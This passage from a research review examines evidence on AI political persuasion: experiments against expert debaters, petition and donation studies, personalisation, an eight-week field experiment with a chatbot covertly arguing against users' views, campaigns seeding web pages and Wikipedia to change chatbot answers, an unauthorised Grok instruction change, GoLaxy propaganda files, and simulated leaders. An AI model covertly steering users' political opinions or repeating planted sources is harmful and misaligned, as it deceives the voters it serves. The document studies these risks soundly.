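Better evidence that quantity matters comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

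| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

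The researchers then limited the AI to messages of roughly human length, sent at human speed. It had been writing about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words after a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

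This is strong evidence that the AI won by producing more text, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the restriction reduced the speed, the length and the number of claims together. When the researchers analysed claims and words together, claims were more closely related to persuasion. A long list of claims might persuade because each one adds a little, because one of them happens to suit the listener, or just because it makes the case look strong. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

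The conditions of the contest also favored the AI. Everyone communicated by text, and humans couldn't paste in prepared material or start typing before their partner had replied. A campaigner with prepared answers might close some of the gap. Many campaign conversations also happen by text message, where a 300-word reply would seem out of place, so AI might be no more persuasive there than a very good human. But a campaign can use AI to hold thousands of these conversations at once, and it would struggle to hire thousands of champion debaters.

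Much of the effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of its effect after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 over the same period, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance.

### Getting people to act

A change of opinion helps a party only if people act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and facial recognition. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first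 experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but produced the fewest signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the strategies added 23.7.

The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. This alone proves little, because with only eight strategies, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. It is more telling that opinions moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Converting opponents and mobilising supporters therefore seem to be separate tasks, and a party trying to pass a pension reform would want to use AI for both.

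The result was similar for donations. In the last of the experiments on expert persuaders, AI competed with 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI did so with concrete information about what a donation achieves. When the participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

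People can easily sign a petition or give away part of a bonus on the spot. Voting happens on a fixed day, often weeks after any conversation, and may mean a trip to a polling station. The experiments don't show that a chatbot could get people to do something like that.

### What knowing the person adds

The chatbots in these experiments had large effects while knowing little about the people they were talking to. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried putting personal information in the chatbot's instructions, training the chatbot on it, and training the model that picks the chatbot's replies on it. None of the three methods added more than one point in any experiment. If AI's persuasive power came mainly from modeling its audience well, the third method should have done much better.

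In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to each reader were no more persuasive than its generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear advantage for customised messages.

The best evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 900 people each debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant further towards its side, which means it was more persuasive in about 64% of comparisons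 that weren't ties. Without the facts, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the facts than without them.

Going by those numbers, personal information raised GPT-4's odds by almost half. But each combination of opponent and information had only 150 debates, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts was barely statistically significant. The 2025 project deserves more weight because it was much larger.

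The two results may also be compatible. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't present many facts. A persuader with room for only one argument has more to gain from choosing one that suits the listener. If this explains the difference, personal information could be more useful in text messages and short advertisements than in long conversations. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

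An experiment with a simpler kind of persuasion helps explain why knowing the audience matters so little. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked persuaders to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and holding back others. At first the target was a program that responded only to facts relevant to its preferences. OpenAI's o3 model succeeded 65% of the time when it was shown the program's preferences and the information the program already had, but only 6% of the time when it had to find these out by asking. Humans succeeded 22% of the time when shown the same details and 29% when they had to ask.

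When people played the target, o3 succeeded 51% of the time even when it had to ask about their knowledge and preferences, and being shown this information brought no clear improvement. Human persuaders succeeded about a third of the time in both conditions. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers kept only 78 of o3's conversations with people, and newer models may be better at asking. Still, accurate knowledge of the target was decisive against a strictly rational program and much less important against people, who also respond to confident, well-made arguments. A negotiator with fixed interests may have more in common with the program.

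### Whether richer data or longer relationships would help

People who expect personalisation to become powerful can argue that researchers have mostly tested it with the wrong data. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an argument by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz that tailoring to facts such as age makes little difference unless those facts matter psychologically to the person, and that tailoring to personality and moral values should work better. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones across several experiments with 1,788 participants. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that their own result may be a lower limit on what tailoring can do.

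Relationships might matter even more than data. Every persuader in the large experiments was a stranger, and people trust their friends more than strangers. A chatbot that has helped someone with work and family problems for two years might earn some of the trust they give a friend, and it would have learned which arguments they tend to accept.

Sceptics can reply that a conversation already provides the most useful information. Someone who objects to a pension reform usually says why, and a chatbot can answer the objection without knowing anything else about that person. People may also differ less in what persuades them than advertisers tend to think. In the contest with expert humans, AI had no personal information about the participants but was more persuasive on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 groups the researchers examined.

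Much of the evidence for psychological tailoring also does not measure changes in opinion. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that people rated a political advertisement as more persuasive when it suited their personality, but people can rate an advertisement highly without changing their view.

Poor personalisation can also make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that personalised appeals for donations beat generic ones in only one of two studies, but that appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both. Simulated copies of individuals often get those people's opinions wrong, so a campaign that relied on them could lose more from bad guesses than it gained from good ones.

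There is little direct evidence on longer relationships with chatbots. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile from a questionnaire and some knew nothing about the person. Each day people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, but at much the same rate in all three groups. After the first conversation, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions, though this gap had narrowed by the end. People also told the chatbot with a memory more about themselves as the study went on.

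Repeated contact may therefore build trust whether or not the chatbot knows much about the person. That trust may not make political persuasion easier. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave to charity. The eight-week covert campaign by Velez and colleagues had little effect, although many users never encountered the argument. Experiments with five days of advice or eight weeks of occasional remarks may not predict the effect of using a chatbot meant to persuade every day for years.

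On current evidence, more personal data would probably make a chatbot's arguments only slightly more persuasive. Such data could be more useful for deciding whom to approach and what to ask of them. In the 2025 experiments, people who started out opposed moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. In the petition experiments, existing supporters were the most likely to be persuaded to sign. A campaign that knows where each voter stands can send arguments to opponents and requests for action to supporters. It doesn't need psychological profiles to do this, and many parties' voter files already contain a reasonable guess at each voter's position.

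## From the experiment to the electorate

A campaign that knows which voters to argue with still has to get them into a conversation. Estimating the effect of such conversations on a whole country means multiplying the average effect per person by the number of people who have one and by the share of the effect that lasts until they vote.

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation with a chatbot about basic income shifted the vote by 21 percentage points among the people who talked to it. If 2% of voters have such a conversation and the effect doesn't fade, the national vote moves by 21 × 0.02, or 0.42 points.

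Some elections are decided by less than that. Each voter who changes sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so a shift of 0.42 points closes a gap of 0.84. In the 2020 US presidential election, Joe Biden won Georgia by about 0.2 points, Arizona by 0.3 and Wisconsin by 0.6. If all three states had moved 0.42 points towards Donald Trump, the Electoral College would have tied at 269 to 269.

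This result changes if the effect fades before election day. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the conversations had taken place a month before the election, the shift would have shrunk to about 0.17 points, enough to close a gap of 0.34 points. Biden would still have lost Georgia and Arizona, but he would have kept Wisconsin and won the election. In 2024, the closest state had a margin of almost 0.9 points, so even the full shift would not have flipped any state.

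The example's assumptions also favor the chatbot. It leaves out any conversations the other side might hold, and it assumes that people are as easy to persuade about a presidential candidate as about basic income. It treats the 2% as typical voters, although people who choose to discuss politics tend to have the firmest views.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment to measure exposure and persuasion together, under conditions close to everyday use. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads. People who already used AI could import a summary of what their old assistant had stored about them. For four weeks before any persuasion about basic income began, participants earned money by using the service for tasks such as planning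 trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a version of the chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on basic income, in passing and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary version. People in one of these two groups then each had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

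The researchers chose basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it connects easily with everyday questions about work and money. Even so, the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations, and only 60% of the group ever encountered it. Arguments for basic income fitted into conversations more easily than arguments against it, which often began by conceding the policy's benefits.

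| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

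The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.069 standard deviations. Seven weekly surveys showed no clear sign that it was growing.

The chatbot was capable of persuading people. It ran on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate survey experiment, a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. A similar hidden instruction also worked when people had a reason to stay on the subject. During the familiarisation period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

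Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would find. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Much of the remaining gap between the covert and open conversations is probably because the covert remarks were short, since AI also lost its lead over expert debaters when it couldn't write at length.

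Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away than covert persuasion. The evidence that users would leave is fairly weak. People in the covert group were slightly less willing to keep using the service or recommend it, but they trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Since they were paid to use it, their behaviour is a poor guide to whether ordinary customers would quit.

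### What eight weeks can't show

Many people will use the same assistant for years, perhaps the one that came with their phone or their employer's software. Whether small effects would build up depends on how fast they fade. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that researchers have generally assumed that the effect of one exposure to partisan media fades quickly and that repeated exposures add up.

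The long-run effect depends heavily on how quickly each gain fades. If every eight weeks added 0.034 standard deviations and nothing faded, the total after four years would be roughly 0.9, more than twice the effect of the open conversation. If effects kept fading as fast as they did in the social media test, where about 40% was gone after three weeks, the total would level off below roughly 0.05. The truth could lie between the two, because fading often slows down. In the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If 15% of each eight-week gain lasted for good, the total after four years would be about 0.13 standard deviations. That is a modest change of opinion, but across a whole electorate it could decide a close vote.

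The experiment also provides little evidence about subjects on which people have no opinion. Most voters can work out what they think of basic income from their general politics. But someone choosing between two candidates for a local court may know nothing about either, and a chatbot's answer could be most of what that person ever learns about them. The chatbot wouldn't have to steer the conversation towards the subject, because the voter would have asked.

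The result might be too low because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, they told it to be restrained, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. Other features of the design might have made it too high, including the payments and the choice of an issue on which people were easy to persuade. Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

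### Whether exposure matters more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, who worked on the large laboratory experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that researchers have concentrated on how persuasive messages are when they should have concentrated on how many people see them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually change more minds than a highly persuasive message with an ordinary audience.

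AI may also increase exposure, because a campaign that could once afford a thousand conversations could now afford a million. But people still have to be willing to take part, a limit that Hackenburg and colleagues called a critical bottleneck when they reported their 2025 experiments.

A better reply is that in some contests exposure is already high and roughly equal. If both main parties reach almost every voter through television, neither can multiply its audience by a hundred, and the more persuasive one has the advantage. The argument also has little force in bargaining, where the other side is already listening.

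Tappin's argument is strongest where some people control far more of the public's attention than others do. If the owner of an assistant used by a third of voters could covertly shift the vote among those users by 1 point, the field experiment's estimate, the national vote would move by about 0.33 points. A campaign whose chatbot had the full 21-point laboratory effect on only 1% of voters would move it by 0.21 points. These figures are very uncertain, since the true effect in the field experiment could easily be zero or as high as 3.7 points. They still suggest that weak influence over a large audience can match strong influence over a small one, and that the owners of popular assistants deserve at least as much scrutiny as the campaigns with the best chatbots.

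### Campaigns that hold text conversations

The 2026 US midterms gave the first good indication of how many people will talk to a campaign's AI. Usually a human writes the first text message, and a bot takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns using these bots, which work from material the campaign has approved. One candidate who used them was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI". Convos, one of the companies selling the service, told NPR in July that it hoped to work with more than 100 campaigns that year, up from 10 the year before, and was about halfway there.

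Few people who receive these messages end up in a conversation. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, also about 1%. By its account, 5% to 10% of people reply, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a long conversation, so the 2% in the worked example is about the most a campaign could expect if it texted every voter.

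The possible effect in Wisconsin was therefore small. If all 10,000 people who replied had voted and had moved by the full 21 points, Taylor would have gained 2,100 votes and her margin would have grown by 4,200. She won easily, so this would not have changed the result. Biden's 2020 margin in the state, almost 21,000 votes, was nearly five times that increase. Taylor's real gain was probably much smaller, because a reply may be only a word or two and text messages leave little room for the long, detailed arguments that work best in experiments.

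Exposure through texting could also fall. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts, and that new filters from Apple and others can keep these texts out of the main inbox. If every campaign has a bot that can keep texting indefinitely, voters will presumably ignore more of the messages.

### Campaigns that try to change chatbots' answers

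Voters also go to chatbots on their own, though nobody knows how many do. Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship estimates that about 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. That would be roughly 60 million people. Caucus AI, a company that studies chatbots' political answers, estimates that at least 16 million voters get election information from AI, including the AI answers that appear above search results. A study in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* estimates that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week.

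These figures are hard to reconcile. At 650,000 questions a week, people would ask about 34 million in a year, too few for 60 million voters to have asked even one each. The low estimate came from a study commissioned by a public relations firm, which had no obvious reason to understate the number. Anthropic data cited by Velez and colleagues also point to limited use. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation.

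But someone who does ask a chatbot wants an answer and gives it their full attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude how she could help stop the Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another challenger. The study in NOTUS found that chatbots would not endorse candidates, so their behaviour seems to depend on how the voter phrases the question.

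Chatbots now search the web before answering questions about current events, which gives campaigns a way to influence their answers. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) follows Dustin Lloyd, who was running in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. A chatbot had recommended his opponent because of her focus on small businesses. Lloyd added questions and answers about himself to his website, and the chatbot then recommended him. One case proves little, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question on different days. However, in a test by Caucus AI, text added to Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes.

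Better-funded campaigns could do much more. Reuters obtained a presentation that a Texas firm, Visigent, had prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed creating hundreds of policy pages and citations designed for chatbots, paying for placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and revising the material until the chatbots' answers matched the candidate's platform. Fees in this business range from hundreds of dollars a month to tens of thousands. The campaign did not answer questions about the presentation, which is a sales pitch and doesn't show that anyone carried out the plan or that it would have worked.

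AI companies say they train their models to resist manipulation by political actors, according to NOTUS, but this training doesn't always work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) describes how AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from a fake video, linked to Russia, that accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Chatbots also make things up without being manipulated. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found that more than a third of AI answers to questions about the vote were inaccurate, and that some chatbots had invented candidates or scandals.

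Nobody seems to have measured how many votes these answers change. Covert persuasion through biased sources could work better than the version Velez and colleagues tested, as they acknowledge, because the voter chose the subject and the whole answer is about it. It is also available to everyone, at least in its cheaper forms. Lloyd needed only a website and some advice, which his opponent could also get.

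### An owner's power over an assistant

A campaign can only try to influence a chatbot's answers from outside, but the company that runs the chatbot can change them directly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

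Whoever made the change, the episode shows how little effort it takes to put a political claim in front of a very large audience. The change did not require a new model, a persuasive strategy or any information about the users. A campaign that texts a million people must hope that 10,000 will reply, but an instruction to an assistant can affect every conversation as soon as someone saves it.

The episode is weaker evidence that such power changes opinions. Users noticed almost at once because the claims had nothing to do with their questions, and the result was ridicule more than persuasion. An owner could avoid this by being subtler, but the field experiment suggests that doing so would lose most of the effect. However, the experiment tested only one change of instructions on one issue. An owner can also choose what a model is trained on and which sources it relies on, and can tilt its answers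 slightly on hundreds of subjects. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) argues that Musk has shaped Grok in his own ideological image. Such a broad tilt would reach more voters than a campaign about basic income did, but it would also give outsiders more chances to detect it by comparing answers across models and over time.

### The GoLaxy documents

Governments can use AI to spread propaganda through accounts that pose as ordinary people. The most detailed public evidence concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be its internal documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions seems to have leaked them, according to the New York Times' *China Turns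 to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Axios could not independently verify them when it published *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, but Goldstein and Benson have since made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that collects posts from Chinese and Western social media, builds profiles of individuals and is meant to produce messages tailored to them. GoLaxy claims to have profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and to track more than 2,000 other American political and public figures, along with thousands of right-wing influencers. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) describes the 117 as sitting lawmakers, while The New York Times says they include former members. All the members listed in the documents are Republicans.

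The evidence of actual operations concerns Hong Kong and Taiwan. In Hong Kong, according to the documents, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages playing down opposition to the 2020 national security law. In December 2023, a month before Taiwan's presidential election, it recommended messages to exploit divisions in public opinion and hurt the ruling Democratic Progressive Party. It is unclear whether GoPro automatically wrote or posted any of these messages. Most of the documents have no date, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so part of the work probably involved little generative AI.

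GoLaxy denies running a bot network, profiling people psychologically or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It told The New York Times that its products rely mainly on open-source data and that it does not specially collect data on American officials. After the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. Former US officials said that American spy agencies had information confirming that GoLaxy worked for Chinese intelligence and security agencies, but they had seen no sign that it had run a campaign in the United States.

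There is much less evidence that any of this changed opinions. GoLaxy wrote that its system had "already produced certain political effects", but a company that sells propaganda to a government has an incentive to say so. The Democratic Progressive Party kept Taiwan's presidency in 2024, though in a weaker position, and former officials and experts disagree about whether the campaign had any effect. During the pandemic, the company used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies, but public opposition still forced China to abandon those policies.

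Reaching an audience seems to have been hard for GoLaxy too. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that the company was short of money and had trouble creating fake people on platforms such as Facebook. To avoid detection, each false identity had to post from one device and keep to one time zone, so running many of them was expensive. Researchers who traced accounts named in the files found them at an early stage and not yet part of a sophisticated campaign. But Ohlberg also describes GoLaxy as one firm in a large, competitive Chinese industry that mainly monitors and steers opinion at home. There the government can censor replies and platforms don't work against its contractors, so reaching an audience is much easier.

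The documents don't show how detailed the profiles of American politicians are or what GoLaxy does with them. A detailed profile of a member of Congress could help someone predict how the member would respond to an offer or a threat, but these profiles may contain little more than public posts and voting records.

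## Simulating leaders, legislators and rival governments

Someone can turn a profile of a politician into a counterpart model by giving it to a language model and asking questions. The party with the pension reform could do this with the leader of the smaller party it needs in its coalition. It would have much more material on that leader than on any voter, but errors in a model of one leader can't cancel out the way errors about individual voters can in an average.

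### From a profile to a range of responses

To simulate a leader, builders start with the person's speeches, interviews, votes and career. A government can add reports from its spies and diplomats. As with simulated voters, builders can put this material in the prompt or use it to fine-tune the model. They can also let the model look up passages as needed. The user then questions the simulated leader or plays against it by making an offer, reading the reply and responding. Because the answers vary from run to run, users have to repeat the exercise to see how often the simulated leader accepts, refuses or asks for more.

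One public example is *ARENA*, a platform from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank. Each simulated leader has a five-layer psychological profile based on ratings by political psychologists. HCSS's *Know Thy Enemy, Know Thyself* (2026) simulated how seven leaders, representing Russia, Ukraine, the United States, France, Germany, Britain and NATO, might respond if a ceasefire in Ukraine broke down. It combined four ways the ceasefire could fail with four outside shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan or a cyberattack on Europe's power grid, and ran each of the 16 combinations ten times.

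Ten runs give only a rough idea of how the simulated leaders behave. If they escalated the crisis in three of the ten, their underlying escalation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. More runs would narrow that range, but would not make the simulated leaders behave more like the real ones.

Parties and governments are harder to simulate than individuals, because they reach decisions through many people who disagree. Developers can simulate a party as a single speaker defending its manifesto, or simulate its members separately. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) takes the second approach. It gives each lawmaker an AI agent connected to their speeches, votes and other records, then links each party's agents into a "digital twin" of the party. This could reveal divisions that don't show up in votes, since lawmakers often vote together out of discipline. A governing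 party might find that half of a prospective partner's members would accept a pension reform that their leader opposes.

But simulated groups may agree too readily. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments, replacing the people with GPT-4o agents. The experiments tested whether people take more risks when a choice is about losses, whether they read hostile intent into an ambiguous military incident, and whether they think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary. Some groups decided as equals, while in others a leader decided after hearing from advisers. The simulated groups' decisions shifted in the same direction as the human groups' in five of six comparisons. But on two of the three tasks, members of the simulated groups ended with more similar views than members of the human groups.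 A simulation like this could miss the split that the governing party hopes to find in the smaller party.

### Rehearsal, drafting and prediction

*CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, reports that the US Central Intelligence Agency spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual foreign presidents and prime ministers. It helps them write profiles that predict how leaders will behave, which the agency's analysts have long done by combining secret intelligence with public information. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply it had built the tool. The story gives no figures on how often the virtual leaders respond as the real ones do.

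How accurate such a tool needs to be depends on its use. A negotiator who rehearses against a simulated opponent wants to find weak points in their own case. The simulated opponent has to be plausible and difficult, but it can be useful even if the real opponent would behave differently. *Russia–Ukraine Peace & Stability* (Taylor, 2026) describes a prototype that could serve this purpose. Taylor, a retired defence analyst, used GPT to help run a game about peace talks between the two countries.

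Drafting requires more accuracy, although a person can check the text before anyone relies on it. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked them to write the official justification for each. An AI judge scored how closely the results matched the real justifications, and the best three models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5. The models did well on standard proposals, such as those that put a European Union directive into national law, but invented plausible-sounding reasons for politically unusual ones. The politicians behind a proposal would notice the invented reasons because they know why they wrote it, but a rival using the model to work out their motives would not.

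Prediction is the most demanding use of a simulated leader, because the simulation has to do what the real leader would do. HCSS says that its platform, ARENA, is not a forecasting tool and offers its findings as hypotheses for discussion.

### Predicting votes in legislatures

Legislators are the easiest politicians to test a model on, because they vote often and in public. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) simulated 432 members of the US House of Representatives. Each agent had a profile covering the member's party, committees, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. For each bill, the agent considered its own judgement, its constituents' wishes and its party leaders' wishes. Agents representing party leaders, committee chairs and other members with a special interest in the bill voted first, and the rest saw those votes before deciding.

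With GPT-4o-mini, the system predicted 91% to 92% of votes correctly. Older statistical models predicted 81% to 87% correctly when trained on few past votes, but the best of them reached almost 92% when trained on more. The language model's main advantage was therefore that it needed less data, which would help most in predicting the votes of newly elected members.

Li and colleagues did not compare their system with the simplest rule, which is that members vote with their party. House members usually do, so that rule might have scored nearly as well. The system seems to have relied heavily on party and leadership. Its accuracy fell from 91.8% to 80.7% when the researchers removed the stage in which leaders voted first. Replacing members' names and the bill numbers with random numbers lowered accuracy by only one point. This suggests that the system was not simply reproducing votes from its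 training data, and that it needed little information about individual members beyond their records.

A party trying to pass a close bill already knows how most members will vote and needs to identify the few who might rebel. An 8% error rate across 432 members means about 35 wrong predictions, and many votes are decided by smaller margins.

The European Parliament is a harder test because members belong to both a national party and a European group, and the two may disagree. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, tested four models on 47 important votes by 710 members in 2024. The models received each member's personal and political details, along with anonymised speeches from the debate before the vote. The best result was a weighted F1 score of 0.793. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many votes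 of each kind a model finds and how often its predictions of that kind are right. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so always predicting "in favour" would have scored 0.666. The best result was a little over a third of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

Most of the gain from adding personal details again came from national party. A smaller model scored 0.681 when given only a member's name, 0.722 with name and national party, and 0.728 with the full set of details. The best model almost never predicted an abstention, and it did worst on groups at the edges of the political spectrum. It also read speeches from the final debate, which would not be available to a negotiator who needs the prediction weeks earlier to change a bill and win votes.

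### Predicting coalition agreements

Coalition talks are closer to the situation of the party with the pension reform. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 agents to represent pairs of parties that had governed together in six European countries. The agents argued over which statements from the parties' manifestos would enter the coalition agreement in full, in part or not at all. Averaged across the 12 parties, the simulated bargaining scored 46.5 out of 100, while asking the same model directly for the answer scored 45.7. The scores were this close even though the bargaining agents received feedback on how close they were to the real outcome. Current models are far better than GPT-3.5, but the result shows that acting out a negotiation does not necessarily improve the forecast.

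In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) built a more elaborate simulation, of the coalition talks after the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They trained a separate version of a language model for each of the three parties that formed the government and let each consult its party's manifesto. The simulated parties negotiated over 22 policy areas, and the largest party's model drafted the agreement. Another language model then checked each provision against the real agreement.

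| Provisions or statements | Fully in the real agreement | Partly | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All simulated provisions, Flanders | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |
| Simulated provisions that kept a manifesto promise intact | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Simulated provisions invented during the talks | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |
| Real manifesto statements, six other countries | 13.3% | 45.3% | 41.4% |

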